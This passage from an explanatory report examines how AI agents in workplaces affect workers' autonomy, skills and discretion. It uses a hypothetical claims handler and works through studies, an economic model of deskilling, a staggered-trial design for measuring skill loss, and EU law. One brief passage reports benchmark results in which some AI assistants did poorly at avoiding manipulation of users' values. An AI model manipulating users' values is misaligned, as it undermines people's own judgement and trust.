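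Hosanagar and Ahn deliberately barred students in the Human Confirmation group from suggesting ideas, even when they saw how to improve a story, and the students depended on a model that is now very old. A current model would probably write a better story alone, which could shrink or reverse the loss of quality. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to last longer, because they trace it to people's wish to use their own judgement. They also suggest that confirmation may suit routine work that nobody enjoys.

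A claims handler who checks the agent's proposed sums is in much the same position as the Human Confirmation group. She could move closer to Human Creativity by studying the photographs and deciding what the policy covers, then having the agent calculate the sum and write the letter. The experiment suggests she would like this better, but it can't show whether she would stay better at the job, because the students never wrote another story without AI.

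### Partners that leave people something to do

An agent also affects people through the work it leaves them. In *Human–AI collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2026), 287 people played a computer game in which a person and an AI each steered a marker around a circle to catch moving targets for a joint score. Each person played with two of five AI partners and chose the one they preferred.

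One partner ignored the person and went for the most rewarding sequence of targets, including ones the person was already chasing. It scored more than any other partner, but people scored least beside it and chose it only 22% of the time. The most popular partner, chosen 64% of the time, planned the same way but avoided any target the person was heading for. Teams with this partner scored about as much as teams with the first, so in this game people could have the partner they liked with little or no loss of output.

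Neither the AI's score nor the person's own score predicted these choices well. People preferred partners whose scores were close to theirs, and minded scoring below their partner more than scoring above it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided partners that took targets they were chasing. In a second experiment, Mayer and colleagues offered 93 people a $2 bonus if their team's score was in the top half. The considerate partner became even more popular (74%), and the selfish one remained the least popular (31%).

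Two of the other partners show how an employer could satisfy this preference well or badly. One went for the least valuable targets and left people the best ones. An insurer that copied it would leave handlers the claims that need judgement, which would also give them practice. The other paused before each move to match the person's pace. An insurer that copied that would slow the agent down so that handlers compared better with it, which might make them feel more competent without improving their skill. The players spent only three minutes with each partner at a time and never played alone, so the experiments measure how much players liked their partners, not lasting motivation or unaided skill.

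### Five features of a good job

Managers can't directly change how autonomous somebody feels, but they can change her job. *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) describes which features to change. It groups the features that earlier research had linked to motivation and strain into five characteristics, which give the model its name. The last column below applies each one to the claims handler.

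| Characteristic | What it covers | A change that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of tasks and skills, processing information, solving problems | She checks finished letters all day |
| Mastery | Feedback from the job and from other people, a clear role | She never hears which settlements customers disputed |
| Autonomous | Choice over decisions, timing and methods | The agent fixes the sum and the order of the files |
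| Relational | Support from others, contact with the people who benefit, work that matters to them | The agent makes all the phone calls |
| Tolerable | Manageable workload, little conflict between roles or between work and home | Her target doubles because the agent is fast |

Self-determination theory establishes that people have needs, while SMART focuses on how work can meet them (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). SMART also covers workload, which isn't one of the three needs. An influential 1976 model of motivating work left out the demands that drive burnout, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*. An agent could leave the handler's discretion intact and still exhaust her by doubling the number of files she has to judge.

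Parker and Knight found that survey answers from 1,107 workers fitted the five groups, and found the same with another 709. Among 573 people surveyed three times, each group of features predicted later job satisfaction, directly or through its effect on how people saw their work. These studies were not about AI. Jooss, Solnet and colleagues applied the model to AI in service jobs in *Artificial intelligence and work design*, and concluded that the effects vary by system and sector. For example, an AI that takes over repetitive tasks can make a job more stimulating, while one that writes fluently can leave people working as clerks and curators.

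The "autonomous" characteristic is close to discretion, but "mastery" is less about unaided skill than its name suggests. It covers feedback and a clear role, so a claims handler could score high on it and still be unable to settle a claim without the agent.

### From assistants to agents

An assistant that suggests the next sentence or line of code leaves a worker many small choices. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) distinguishes this kind of autonomy from the freedom to choose goals. In the paper, programmers with a "co-pilot" can accept or reject each suggestion, but the tool constrains their larger choices. Programmers with an agent decide what to build but lose control over how the agent builds it. One programmer reported having become "lazier and dependent."

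Whether an agent gives a worker more or less discretion therefore depends on who sets its task. If the handler tells the agent which claims to settle and by what principles, she gains a kind of authority that an assistant would not give her. If the company sets the task and she receives the results, she loses the small decisions without gaining larger ones, and her job is again close to Human Confirmation.

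In four workshops, Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of students' answers. Many checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or to judge borderline cases. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully, and have contact with other reviewers. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve considerations for designing review software, but have not tested whether software built this way keeps reviewers motivated or helps them catch more errors.

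No experiment described here randomly assigned workers to either an assistant or an agent and then compared how well their needs were met and how skilled they were without AI. The evidence on assistants may understate how much agents erode skill, because people who delegate whole tasks practise less. It may also understate how much agents support autonomy when workers direct them.

### When the employer requires it

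Being required to use a tool can frustrate the need for autonomy, but a policy does not always make clear whether use is voluntary. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a paper on AI in journalism, argues that officially voluntary participation can be compulsory in practice, for example when it affects performance reviews.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied an explicit requirement to use an AI assistant at a large medical-device company in China. In the first month after its release, fewer than 15% of staff used it. The company then required about 5,000 employees to send it at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for repeated failures. Another 31% of staff tried it in the next month. But the queries piled up towards the end of the month, 12% of users sent exactly 200, and 31% of all queries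 were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

Three months later, after staff complained, headquarters halved the target. Some branches passed the change on to staff at once, some did so later, and 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches month by month. The lower target cut each employee's queries by about 29 a month, and about 90% of that drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

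Gong and colleagues attribute the rise in sales to staff spending less time filling the quota and using the tool in more valuable ways. The time saved on 29 mostly trivial queries seems too small to explain all of the rise. Relief from pressure might explain some of it, but the study did not measure how staff felt. The branches were not randomly chosen, and those that acted quickly on the memo may have had better managers, although sales had followed similar trends beforehand. Because the study compares a strict requirement with a milder one, it can't show what would have happened if use had been voluntary. It also gives no evidence about skill.

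### Why a manager might let skills run down

An employer that sets usage targets decides how much practice its staff get. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, built an economic model of that decision. In the model, a worker without AI produces output equal to her skill, *S*. If she uses AI for a share *u* of her work, she produces

(1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*.

The first term is what she does herself. In the second term, α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, β is how much her skill adds to the AI's usefulness, and γ reduces the gain from each further task she delegates, because people delegate the easiest ones first. Template-based reports have a high α and a low β. Client strategy has a low α and a high β, because a veteran knows what to ask the AI.

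A worker's skill moves towards her full potential multiplied by the share of work she does without AI. If she uses AI for half her work, her skill eventually settles at half her potential. The speed of this change is κ, and at Caosun and Aral's usual value of 0.3, half of the remaining gap closes in about 2.3 years. Whoever controls the tool chooses *u* to maximise output over time, giving less weight to later years.

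The calculation below uses values from one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations (β and γ of 1, κ of 0.3 and a potential of 1), with α set at 1. The worker plans over ten years and the manager over three. The last row totals all future output from the worker's point of view, giving less weight to later years.

| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 12.5% | 26% |
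| Output at the start | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Output after three years | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| When output drops below 1.00 | | After 7 years | After 4½ years |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Skill in the long run | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Total value to the worker | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The worker who decides for herself ends up slightly less productive than if she had never used AI. She knowingly accepts this because she values seven good years more than the later loss. The manager, who expects to move on, chooses twice as much AI use. When the manager leaves after three years, output is still above its old level, so the decision looks like a success. But the worker has lost skill, and over her whole career she does worse than if the company had never bought the tool. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. The worker loses only 0.3% in this example, but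 she would lose more if her skill also had value outside the job, for instance in finding a new one.

Caosun and Aral divide deployments into five regimes according to α and β. Their examples are illustrations, not measurements.

| Regime | Use of AI | Long-run result, compared with no AI | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Same | Plumbing |
| II | Partial | Worse | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
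| III | Full | Worse | Customer-service scripting |
| IV | Partial | Better | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | Full | Better | Data entry |

The trap arises in regime II, where output rises first and falls later. Output also rises at first in regime IV, so we can't tell the two apart from early output. In the example above, the long-run result changes from worse to better once α exceeds 1.25.

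If β is low, staff can also split into two groups. Weaker workers gain most from the AI, so they use it more, lose skill and then have even more reason to use it. Stronger workers use it little and keep improving. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, workers who start below a third of their potential end up with no skill, and the rest reach their full potential. The claims trainee could start below that level simply because the agent arrived before she had learned the job.

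The result depends most on the assumption that using AI always reduces practice and never teaches anything. The customer-support agents who kept their extra speed during outages are a counterexample, and they come from the field used as the example for regime III. Caosun and Aral acknowledge this limit and note that workers may gain new skills, such as directing agents. The model also assumes that skill falls in proportion to AI use, even for experienced workers, but the experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss.

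The model also holds the AI's quality fixed. As AI improves, α rises, and a deployment can move from regime II to regime IV or V before the worker feels any loss. But people may engage less with the AI's output as they get used to it, which would lower β. The model is best read as an explanation of how a well-informed manager could still harm staff, and its figures don't predict how much harm any real deployment will do.

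### Which protections have researchers tested?

Based on interviews and workshops about the experience of more than fifty companies, MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) recommends that employers protect skills by using AI on bottlenecks that both they and their staff want removed, promoting learning, preserving teamwork, and planting errors to keep people vigilant. The evidence for particular measures is uneven.

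| Measure | Tested or proposed? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of answers | Tested on school pupils | Mostly prevented the harm from AI that gave answers, but pupils did no better than those without AI |
| Writing down one's own position before using AI | Tested on students and early-career workers | They later wrote as well alone as people who had never had AI |
| Person plans, AI drafts | Tested on students | More satisfying than confirming the AI's work; no test of skill |
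| Lower usage targets | Tested across a company's branches | Less wasted use and higher sales; no test of skill |
| Regular practice without AI | Proposed | Pilots practise flying by hand between automated flights |
| Rotation between work with and without AI | No test as a protection | Polish doctors alternated, and still found fewer growths on days without AI |
| Learning the whole job before getting AI | Proposed | Follows from Caosun and Aral's model |
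| AI handles routine cases and passes on ambiguous ones | Proposed | Would concentrate people's effort where judgement counts |
| Planted errors and rewards for catching them | Proposed as a protection | Planted errors measure over-reliance, but may not reduce it |

Having people think before they use the AI has the best support, although the evidence is a single essay experiment that retested people soon afterwards. The claims handler could do this by writing down what she thinks a claim is worth before she sees the agent's figure. Doing so on every claim would use up much of the time the agent saves, so an insurer might ask for it only where a padded estimate is likely.

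The Polish result is only weak evidence against rotation, because the centres were not trying to preserve skill and the fall may have had other causes. Regular unaided practice might work better if people also got feedback on their mistakes. A doctor who overlooks a growth does not get that feedback.

Caosun and Aral argue that telling managers about skill loss will not be enough, because the manager in their model already knows about it. They propose tying part of a manager's pay to how capable the staff are several years later, much as companies delay executives' share awards. An insurer that wanted to try this would need to record what its handlers could do without the agent, starting before it introduced the agent.

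## How can an employer measure what an AI deployment does to its staff?

Some employers now schedule work without AI, but they rarely check what it achieves. For *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026) surveyed 70 senior executives. Half had noticed skills declining in their organisations, but only one company in ten had a strategy or targeted initiative to counter the decline. The exceptions include an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month. The website No AI Fridays urges software teams to switch off their AI assistants one day a week. Neither programme's published description includes a test of what people can do unaided, and without one an employer can't tell whether the sessions preserve skills.

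The most useful guidance comes from medicine and aviation. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of eye specialists and airline safety staff, point out that hospitals can't detect deskilling without measuring skill. They propose that clinicians do a minimum number of cases without AI, which hospitals would use as a benchmark. They also propose that hospitals occasionally withdraw the AI without warning. One of their few examples of regular testing is the UK's diabetic eye-screening programme, which checks the accuracy of the people who grade its images.

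Employers also need a way to tell whether the AI caused any change they find. Suppose the claims handler's company has 1,500 claims staff in 75 teams of 20 and has not yet introduced the agent. It could design a study as follows.

### Choose the skills, then take a baseline

The company should test only two or three skills, because each test takes up working time. The best skills to test are those handlers would need immediately if the agent were down or wrong, such as spotting a padded repair estimate and deciding whether the policy covers the damage. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* applies a similar standard to people who perform ultrasound scans.

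An employer has to turn each skill into a task with a right answer. The executives in Goel and colleagues' survey thought judgement and decision-making were most at risk, but nobody can score judgement directly. An employer can instead test whether a claims handler notices that a builder has charged twice for the same ceiling, because two auditors can agree on the result.

Every team then does the tests and questionnaires before any team gets the agent. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest kind of skill failure to see, because earlier assessments showed that the person was competent. That is true only if somebody made those assessments. Ordinary files can't replace a missing assessment later, because work done with AI can hide differences in skill, as Yao notes of practice records.

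The company should collect the baseline before it announces which teams go first, since the announcement could please or worry people. It also needs two versions of the test. Half of each team takes version A first and the other half version B, and they swap at the next round. Otherwise a harder second test could look like a loss of skill.

### Stagger the rollout in random order

The company introduces the agent to 25 teams at a time, in random order. *Power for Stepped-Wedge Trials*, a 2026 guide to such trials, recommends them when an organisation expects the change to help and has to introduce it everywhere. Few companies could train 75 teams in one week, so the delay is a smaller drawback than it might seem.

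| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 teams | Baseline, then agent arrives | 6 months' use | 12 months' use | 18 months' use |
| Next 25 teams | Baseline | No agent yet; arrives after the tests | 6 months' use | 12 months' use |
| Last 25 teams | Baseline | No agent yet | No agent yet; arrives after the tests | 6 months' use |

At months 6 and 12, the company compares the teams that have the agent with those still waiting for it. A stormy winter or a reorganisation affects both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. The results of the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies are hard to interpret because the studies had no such waiting group.

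The company randomises whole teams because colleagues share files and advice, and a handler without the agent could ask a teammate who has it to run a claim through it. Both groups must also keep receiving the same mix of claims, because teams with the agent would look less skilled than they are if managers sent them the harder ones.

Trainees who join teams still waiting for the agent learn the job without it, so they provide the comparison group that studies of never-skilling usually lack. The comparison works only if the company assigns new staff without regard to which teams have the agent.

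The design is weakest on long-term effects. By month 18 every team has the agent, so the company has no randomised comparison for any loss that takes two years to develop. It could ask the last teams to wait longer, but those teams might object if they wanted the tool.

### Use four instruments together

The study uses a questionnaire, tests without the agent, planted errors and records of discretion, because each misses something that another can catch.

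| Instrument | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Needs questionnaire | Pressure, isolation, a sense of being useless | Loss of skill, and limits that staff have not noticed |
| AI-off test | Skill that people lost or never learned | Whether they use the skill once the agent has proposed a sum |
| Planted errors | Wrong sums that people approve on an ordinary day | Whether they couldn't see the error or didn't look |
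| Records of discretion | Narrower rules, and overrides that supervisors reverse | Whether an override was right, and whether anyone minds the rules |

For the questionnaire, the company could use the 24-statement scale by Olafsen and colleagues. Staff would answer the statements about feeling competent twice, once for work with the agent and once for work without it. Their answers would not be evidence of skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found substantial concern about losing procedural skills, but the researchers warn that they measured perceptions and collected no data on performance.

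In an AI-off test, the company has people do a normal task without the AI. It can give everyone the same prepared files, whose right answers it knows, or it can withhold the agent from a small random share of live claims and have auditors check the results. *Managing the Human Fallback* calls the second kind "no-AI holdout tasks" and also suggests using the cases people handle alone when the AI fails. Prepared files allow a fairer comparison because every handler faces the same difficulties. Live files are more realistic and give handlers a real customer to care about. The company could use prepared files for its main result and a few live ones to check that the test reflects real work.

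The timing of the test can help separate lost skill from the habit of relying on the agent to flag problems, which should fade sooner. The company could randomly assign half the people to take the test on their first morning without the agent and the other half after a week without it. If only the first half do worse than the waiting teams, the cause is probably the habit.

Planted errors tell the company more if it uses similar faulty files in the AI-off tests. Suppose handlers miss padded estimates at these rates:

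| Who, and how they worked | Padded estimates missed |
|---|---|
| Waiting teams, without the agent | 40% |
| Teams with the agent, in an AI-off test | 55% |
| Teams with the agent, shown its wrong sum | 70% |

Even without AI, handlers miss 40%. The 15-point gap between the first two rows suggests a loss of skill, which practice might restore. The 15-point gap between the last two suggests that people defer to a sum they could have corrected, which the company might reduce by asking them to write down their own figure first. To make the comparison fair, the company should also slip some of these files into ordinary work in both groups, because people look harder when they know they are taking a test. In every case, it must stop a wrong payment before it reaches a customer.

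To record discretion, the company notes whether the handler can make each decision in a claim alone, needs approval or has no say. These decisions might be the sum, the order of the files or the wording of the letter. The company then counts how often she overrides the agent and how often a supervisor reverses her. Neither the rules nor the counts are enough by themselves. If handlers may override freely but nobody does, the agent may be excellent, or overriding may take ten minutes of form-filling. Ong and colleagues suggest monitoring how often people agree with the AI as a check on over-reliance, but an acceptance rate doesn't show whether people accept wrong answers, so the company still needs to plant errors and see whether handlers catch them.

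The company could also link how each person uses the agent to their later test results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* found no study of general-purpose assistants that did this at a meaningful scale. This could show whether handlers who ask the agent to explain its sums keep more skill than those who only approve them. But because people choose how they use the agent, it couldn't show whether asking for explanations caused the difference.

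### How many people and files the study needs

For a questionnaire score, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of that size four times in five. For a difference of 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 392 people per group. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of 0.2 is 0.16 points, which is what would happen if about one employee in six marked everything a full point lower and nobody else changed.

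The formula assumes that people's answers are independent, but members of a team share a manager and a workload. The usual correction multiplies the number by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the size of the team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' answers. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95 and each group needs about 765 people. Two groups of that size come to 1,530, slightly more than the whole company.

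Adjusting for people's baseline scores makes up for the shortfall in participants. If those scores correlate at 0.6 with later ones, the adjustment reduces the number of people needed by about 36% (0.6² = 0.36). The table gives the smallest difference that the company could reliably detect at month 6.

| Comparison at month 6 | People with the agent / waiting | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
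| Everyone, no adjustment for baseline | 500 / 1,000 | 0.21 |
| Everyone, adjusted for baseline | 500 / 1,000 | 0.17 |
| Adjusted, if 70% of each team answers | 350 / 700 | 0.19 |
| Trainees only, three per team, no adjustment | 75 / 150 | 0.42 |

For trainees, the study could therefore detect an effect as large as the one in the experiment with software developers (0.74 standard deviations), but it could easily miss an effect half that size.

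For a success rate, the number of cases in each period or group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish study, takes about 820 unaided cases in each period (7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036). That study had fewer in both periods. Detecting a fall from 70% to 64% would take about 960 in each, because results vary more when the success rate is closer to 50%.

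Results for the same handler are also correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, and the correlation between different handlers in a team is 0.02, four files per person make the multiplier 1 + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 19 × 0.02 = 2.82. Each group then needs about 2,320 files, or 580 handlers. Comparing 500 people with 1,000 is as informative as comparing two groups of about 667, which exceeds the 580 needed, so four files per person are enough. Eight files per person would reduce the number of handlers needed only to about 490. For the same total number of files, testing more people is usually more informative than giving each person more files.

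These correlations are guesses, and the company should replace them with figures from its baseline before deciding the size of later rounds. Analysing all the rounds together can add some precision. IMPACT Collaboratory's *A tutorial on sample size calculation* (2020) points to a free calculator for staggered designs.

An insurer that wants separate answers for trainees and veterans should calculate the sample size for each group. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each of two groups, experienced and inexperienced doctors, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. By the formula above, detecting that rise takes about 1,370 examinations per phase. The planned number was enough for both groups together, but each group alone had only about an even chance of showing a real five-point change. The researchers later enlarged the trial, which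 helped.

If the four files take half a day, each handler spends one working day a year on two rounds. Ong and colleagues note that European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, about twice as much time per year.

### What a firm of 50 can learn

A firm of 50 that gave the agent to a random half of its staff could detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and randomizing whole teams instead of individuals would make the smallest detectable difference larger. The firm would do better to give everyone the agent and compare each person with their own baseline. If scores correlate at 0.6 over time, it could then detect an average change of about 0.35 standard deviations. But it couldn't tell whether the agent, a new manager or a difficult winter had caused the change.

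Other parts of the study work well on a small scale. In a firm of 50, planting four errors per person over a year gives 200, enough to estimate the firm's over-reliance rate to within about seven percentage points. Listing who may make which decisions requires no statistics, and a careful conversation with ten people may reveal a problem that the questionnaire does not cover. Ten such firms could pool their results if they agreed on the same test files, and if they also randomized the order in which they introduced the agent, they would have a small staggered trial.

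### What could distort the results

Staff departures can distort the results. Suppose handlers solve 70% of the test files on average, and the best tenth, who solve 90%, resign. The average among those who remain drops to about 68%, although nobody has become worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* gives a reason to expect such departures, since workers in its model prefer employers whose jobs build valuable skills. The company should compare people who took both tests, report how many left each group and how well they had done at baseline, and also treat leaving as an outcome. Other people stay but provide little data. In the Norwegian trial, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, against a target of 100.

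**Waiting teams may use AI secretly.** A handler without the agent can paste a claim into a chatbot on her phone. If three in ten people in the waiting teams rely on AI as much as those with the agent, a true difference of 0.2 would be measured as 0.14, and the company would need twice as many people to detect it. An anonymous question about unapproved tools would show how common this is. The company should still compare the teams as it assigned them, because people who use unapproved tools may differ from those who don't. It can also supervise the AI-off tests in person.

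BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), based on a survey of nearly 9,000 people, describes an early "honeymoon" in which the newness of AI makes work more enjoyable. A questionnaire in the first month would mostly measure that effect, so the first comparison should wait until month 6. The report also concludes that enjoyment lasts only when leaders provide a clear strategy, but BCG has an interest in that conclusion because it sells strategy advice.

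**The AI changes.** Pedersen and colleagues used a single version of their polyp-detection software, but an insurer that refused upgrades for 18 months would end up studying an outdated product. It could instead give each upgrade to every team that has the agent on the same day, record the date, and avoid upgrades in the weeks before a test. The staggered order also helps a little, because the first teams reach six months of use on an older version than the next teams do. If both groups differ from the waiting teams by similar amounts, the upgrade probably mattered little.

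**Staff may not try hard on the tests.** Olafsen and colleagues discarded 120 of 513 responses from their paid online group, including 40 from people who finished in under five minutes and 78 that contradicted themselves. Staff may take more care than online participants, but a busy handler has little reason to think hard about an imaginary flood. This is a bigger problem if the agent has made unaided work feel tedious, because teams with the agent would then do worse from lack of effort and seem to have lost skill. The company should hold the tests in paid time, reduce the day's target to match, and include a few easy files that anyone paying attention would get right. It shouldn't drop everyone who fails the easy files, since that could remove more people from one group than the other, as happened in the first fractions experiment.

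The company will also make dozens of comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance, so it should write down its main measure before it sees any data. For this study, that could be the share of padded estimates that handlers spot in the AI-off test at month 12.

### When measurement becomes surveillance

The records that show whether a handler still has discretion would also let her manager see every time she disagreed with the agent. If she thinks he is counting, she may stop disagreeing. The study would then have caused some of the loss of discretion it was meant to measure, even though the rules had not changed, and the company could wrongly blame the agent. To avoid that mistake, it should log decisions in the same way in the teams still waiting for the agent, for example by counting how often supervisors change the sum a handler sets.

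The numbers also become unreliable when staff are rewarded or penalised for them. Deloitte describes organisations that make AI use a factor in promotion and pay, and suggests that workers may respond by opening the tool, doing the minimum that registers as use and then working as before. Staff at the Chinese medical-device company did much the same to meet their monthly quota. Override counts would be as easy to manipulate. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, has managers assess how well staff challenge AI output, and Goel and colleagues report that this has helped sustain critical thinking, though they give no figures. A claims handler assessed this way might override the agent more often even when it was right, and the company could then learn nothing from her overrides. Goel and colleagues also report that when the software company Salesforce introduced new evaluation criteria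 alongside new technology, staff became anxious and performed worse.

The company can reduce these risks with a written agreement with staff representatives, made before the baseline. It should cover at least the following:

- **Group results only.** Managers see averages for groups of, say, ten or more people. This costs little, because one person's questionnaire score is too noisy to act on anyway.
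- **No use in appraisal, pay or discipline.** The promise is more credible if managers can't get at the individual data. A university or another outside body could hold the key that links code numbers to names, and destroy it on an agreed date.
- **Notice of planted errors.** Staff know that some errors will appear during the year, but not which files contain them. Anyone who misses one learns about it privately afterwards, so that she can learn from it.
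- **A say in the results.** Representatives see the findings when managers do, and agree in advance what would lead the company to change the agent or the rules.

The national registry used in the Norwegian trial identifies each doctor by a code number, and the doctors gave informed consent to the use of their data. Consent is less reliable when the employer asks for it, because staff may not feel free to refuse. German employers generally need the works council's agreement before they introduce technical systems that can monitor staff.

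Linking each person's use of the agent to her test scores is the most intrusive part of the study, but it is also the part that could explain why some people keep their skills and others don't. The company could make this linking voluntary, though the volunteers would probably be people confident of doing well.

Group results may not be enough where one person's lapse can kill someone. Ong and colleagues want hospitals to benchmark individual clinicians, and a patient would reasonably want to know that her own doctor can manage when the AI fails. Such an employer should run a separate certification, without using the study's data, and should publish the standard and retrain anyone who falls short. In claims work, a wrong estimate usually costs money that an auditor can recover, which hardly justifies testing every handler individually.

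## Should these measures decide whether an AI system is deployed?

Suppose that after a year with the agent, the insurer's handlers spot 64% of padded repair estimates in a test without it, while handlers who don't have it yet spot 70%. The company has good evidence that the agent has somewhat reduced its handlers' skill. It could withdraw the agent, keep it and pay for practice, or change nothing. The choice depends on how much loss of skill is acceptable, which the study can't determine.

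### A gate, a condition or a report

An employer can use a result as a gate that decides whether the system launches, as a continuing condition that decides whether the system stays in use and on what terms, or as a report that informs managers and staff but commits nobody to anything. Gates and continuing conditions are both deployment criteria, meaning results that someone must show before putting an AI system to use or maintain while it is in use.

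A deployment gate suits harms that appear quickly. In a four-week pilot, the insurer could find out how many planted errors its handlers miss, which decisions they lose under the new rules, and whether rejecting a proposed sum takes ten minutes of form-filling. It couldn't find out whether two years of approving sums would weaken their judgement. If the insurer introduces the agent in stages, it can require acceptable results from the first teams before extending it to the next, but this would catch only losses that appear between stages.

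A continuing condition can catch slower losses, but it becomes harder to enforce over time. Once the insurer has cut a third of its handlers and doubled the files given to the rest, withdrawing the agent would leave thousands of families waiting for their money, so nobody would believe a threat to do it. To be credible, the condition needs milder responses agreed in advance. For example, a loss of more than three points might trigger paid practice. After a loss of more than five, handlers might settle one file in five without the agent, and the company might have to wait until their scores recover before extending the agent to new kinds of claim.

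If the measures are only reported, they can't stop a deployment by themselves, but people have less reason to distort them. Staff can answer a questionnaire frankly if nothing depends on their answers, and managers can test the skills they are worried about instead of the ones they expect staff to do well on.

### What a developer can test

Developers can test some of the relevant behaviour before employers buy the system. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how far AI assistants support people's control over their own choices. It covers six behaviours, including encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Language models write simulated users' requests and grade the assistants' replies.

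Assistants gave low to moderate support, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, and a single total score would have hidden that weakness. More capable models were not consistently more supportive, which suggests that improving AI alone won't fix the problem. Each model's scores are now out of date because developers have replaced the models.

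No people take part in these tests, so they can't show whether anyone learns anything. An assistant may get full marks for offering an explanation that a busy claims handler never reads.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat users who depend on them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and act, says Claude should not foster reliance that is against a person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it. This standard is close to Deci and Ryan's idea of autonomy, and it works well for people who use AI for their own purposes. It works less well for the claims handler, who might endorse leaving every sum to the agent even though her employer has promised customers that a person checks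 its decisions.

The employer controls much of what determines whether a worker keeps her skills and discretion. It decides how many files she handles and whether she sees the agent's sum before forming her own view, and it may count how often she overrides the agent. The same model could therefore preserve skills in one department and erode them in another.

The design of the AI still matters. In the Turkish school experiment, pupils whose chatbot gave hints mostly avoided the harm caused by a chatbot that gave answers, but the researchers could only discover this by testing the pupils without AI. It would be sensible for developers to publish behaviour tests for each version, and for employers to test their staff using tools the developers provide, such as a setting that hides the agent's sum until the handler has entered her own.

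### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its strongest provisions on people who work with AI do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

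The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

| Duty in the EU | Who has it | Does it apply now? | Does it require a test of skill? |
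|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | All developers and employers that use AI at work | Yes, in a weaker form since July 2026 | No |
| Design systems so that people can oversee them | Developers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| Give oversight to competent people, and tell staff about the system | Employers using high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No, though overseers must be competent |
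| Assess risks to workers' health | Employers generally | Yes | No |
| Inform and consult staff representatives | Employers above a certain size | Yes | No |

Under the original literacy rule, employers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The European Union said the stricter duty had especially burdened smaller companies. Even that duty would not have protected the claims handler's main skill, since she could understand AI very well and still be unable to read a repair estimate.

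The oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14* come closer. Developers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to override or stop the system, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance, and that regulators would find it hard to enforce a duty about awareness. Awareness is also a weak goal, because a handler can understand over-reliance and still miss seven errors in ten. An inspector could much more easily check how many planted errors handlers miss.

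The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. Employers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", which comes close to requiring unaided skill and discretion. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer whose AI had eroded its overseers' competence would arguably breach the first duty, so overseers would have to stay competent for as long as the system is in use. Courts can't test that reading until the rules apply.

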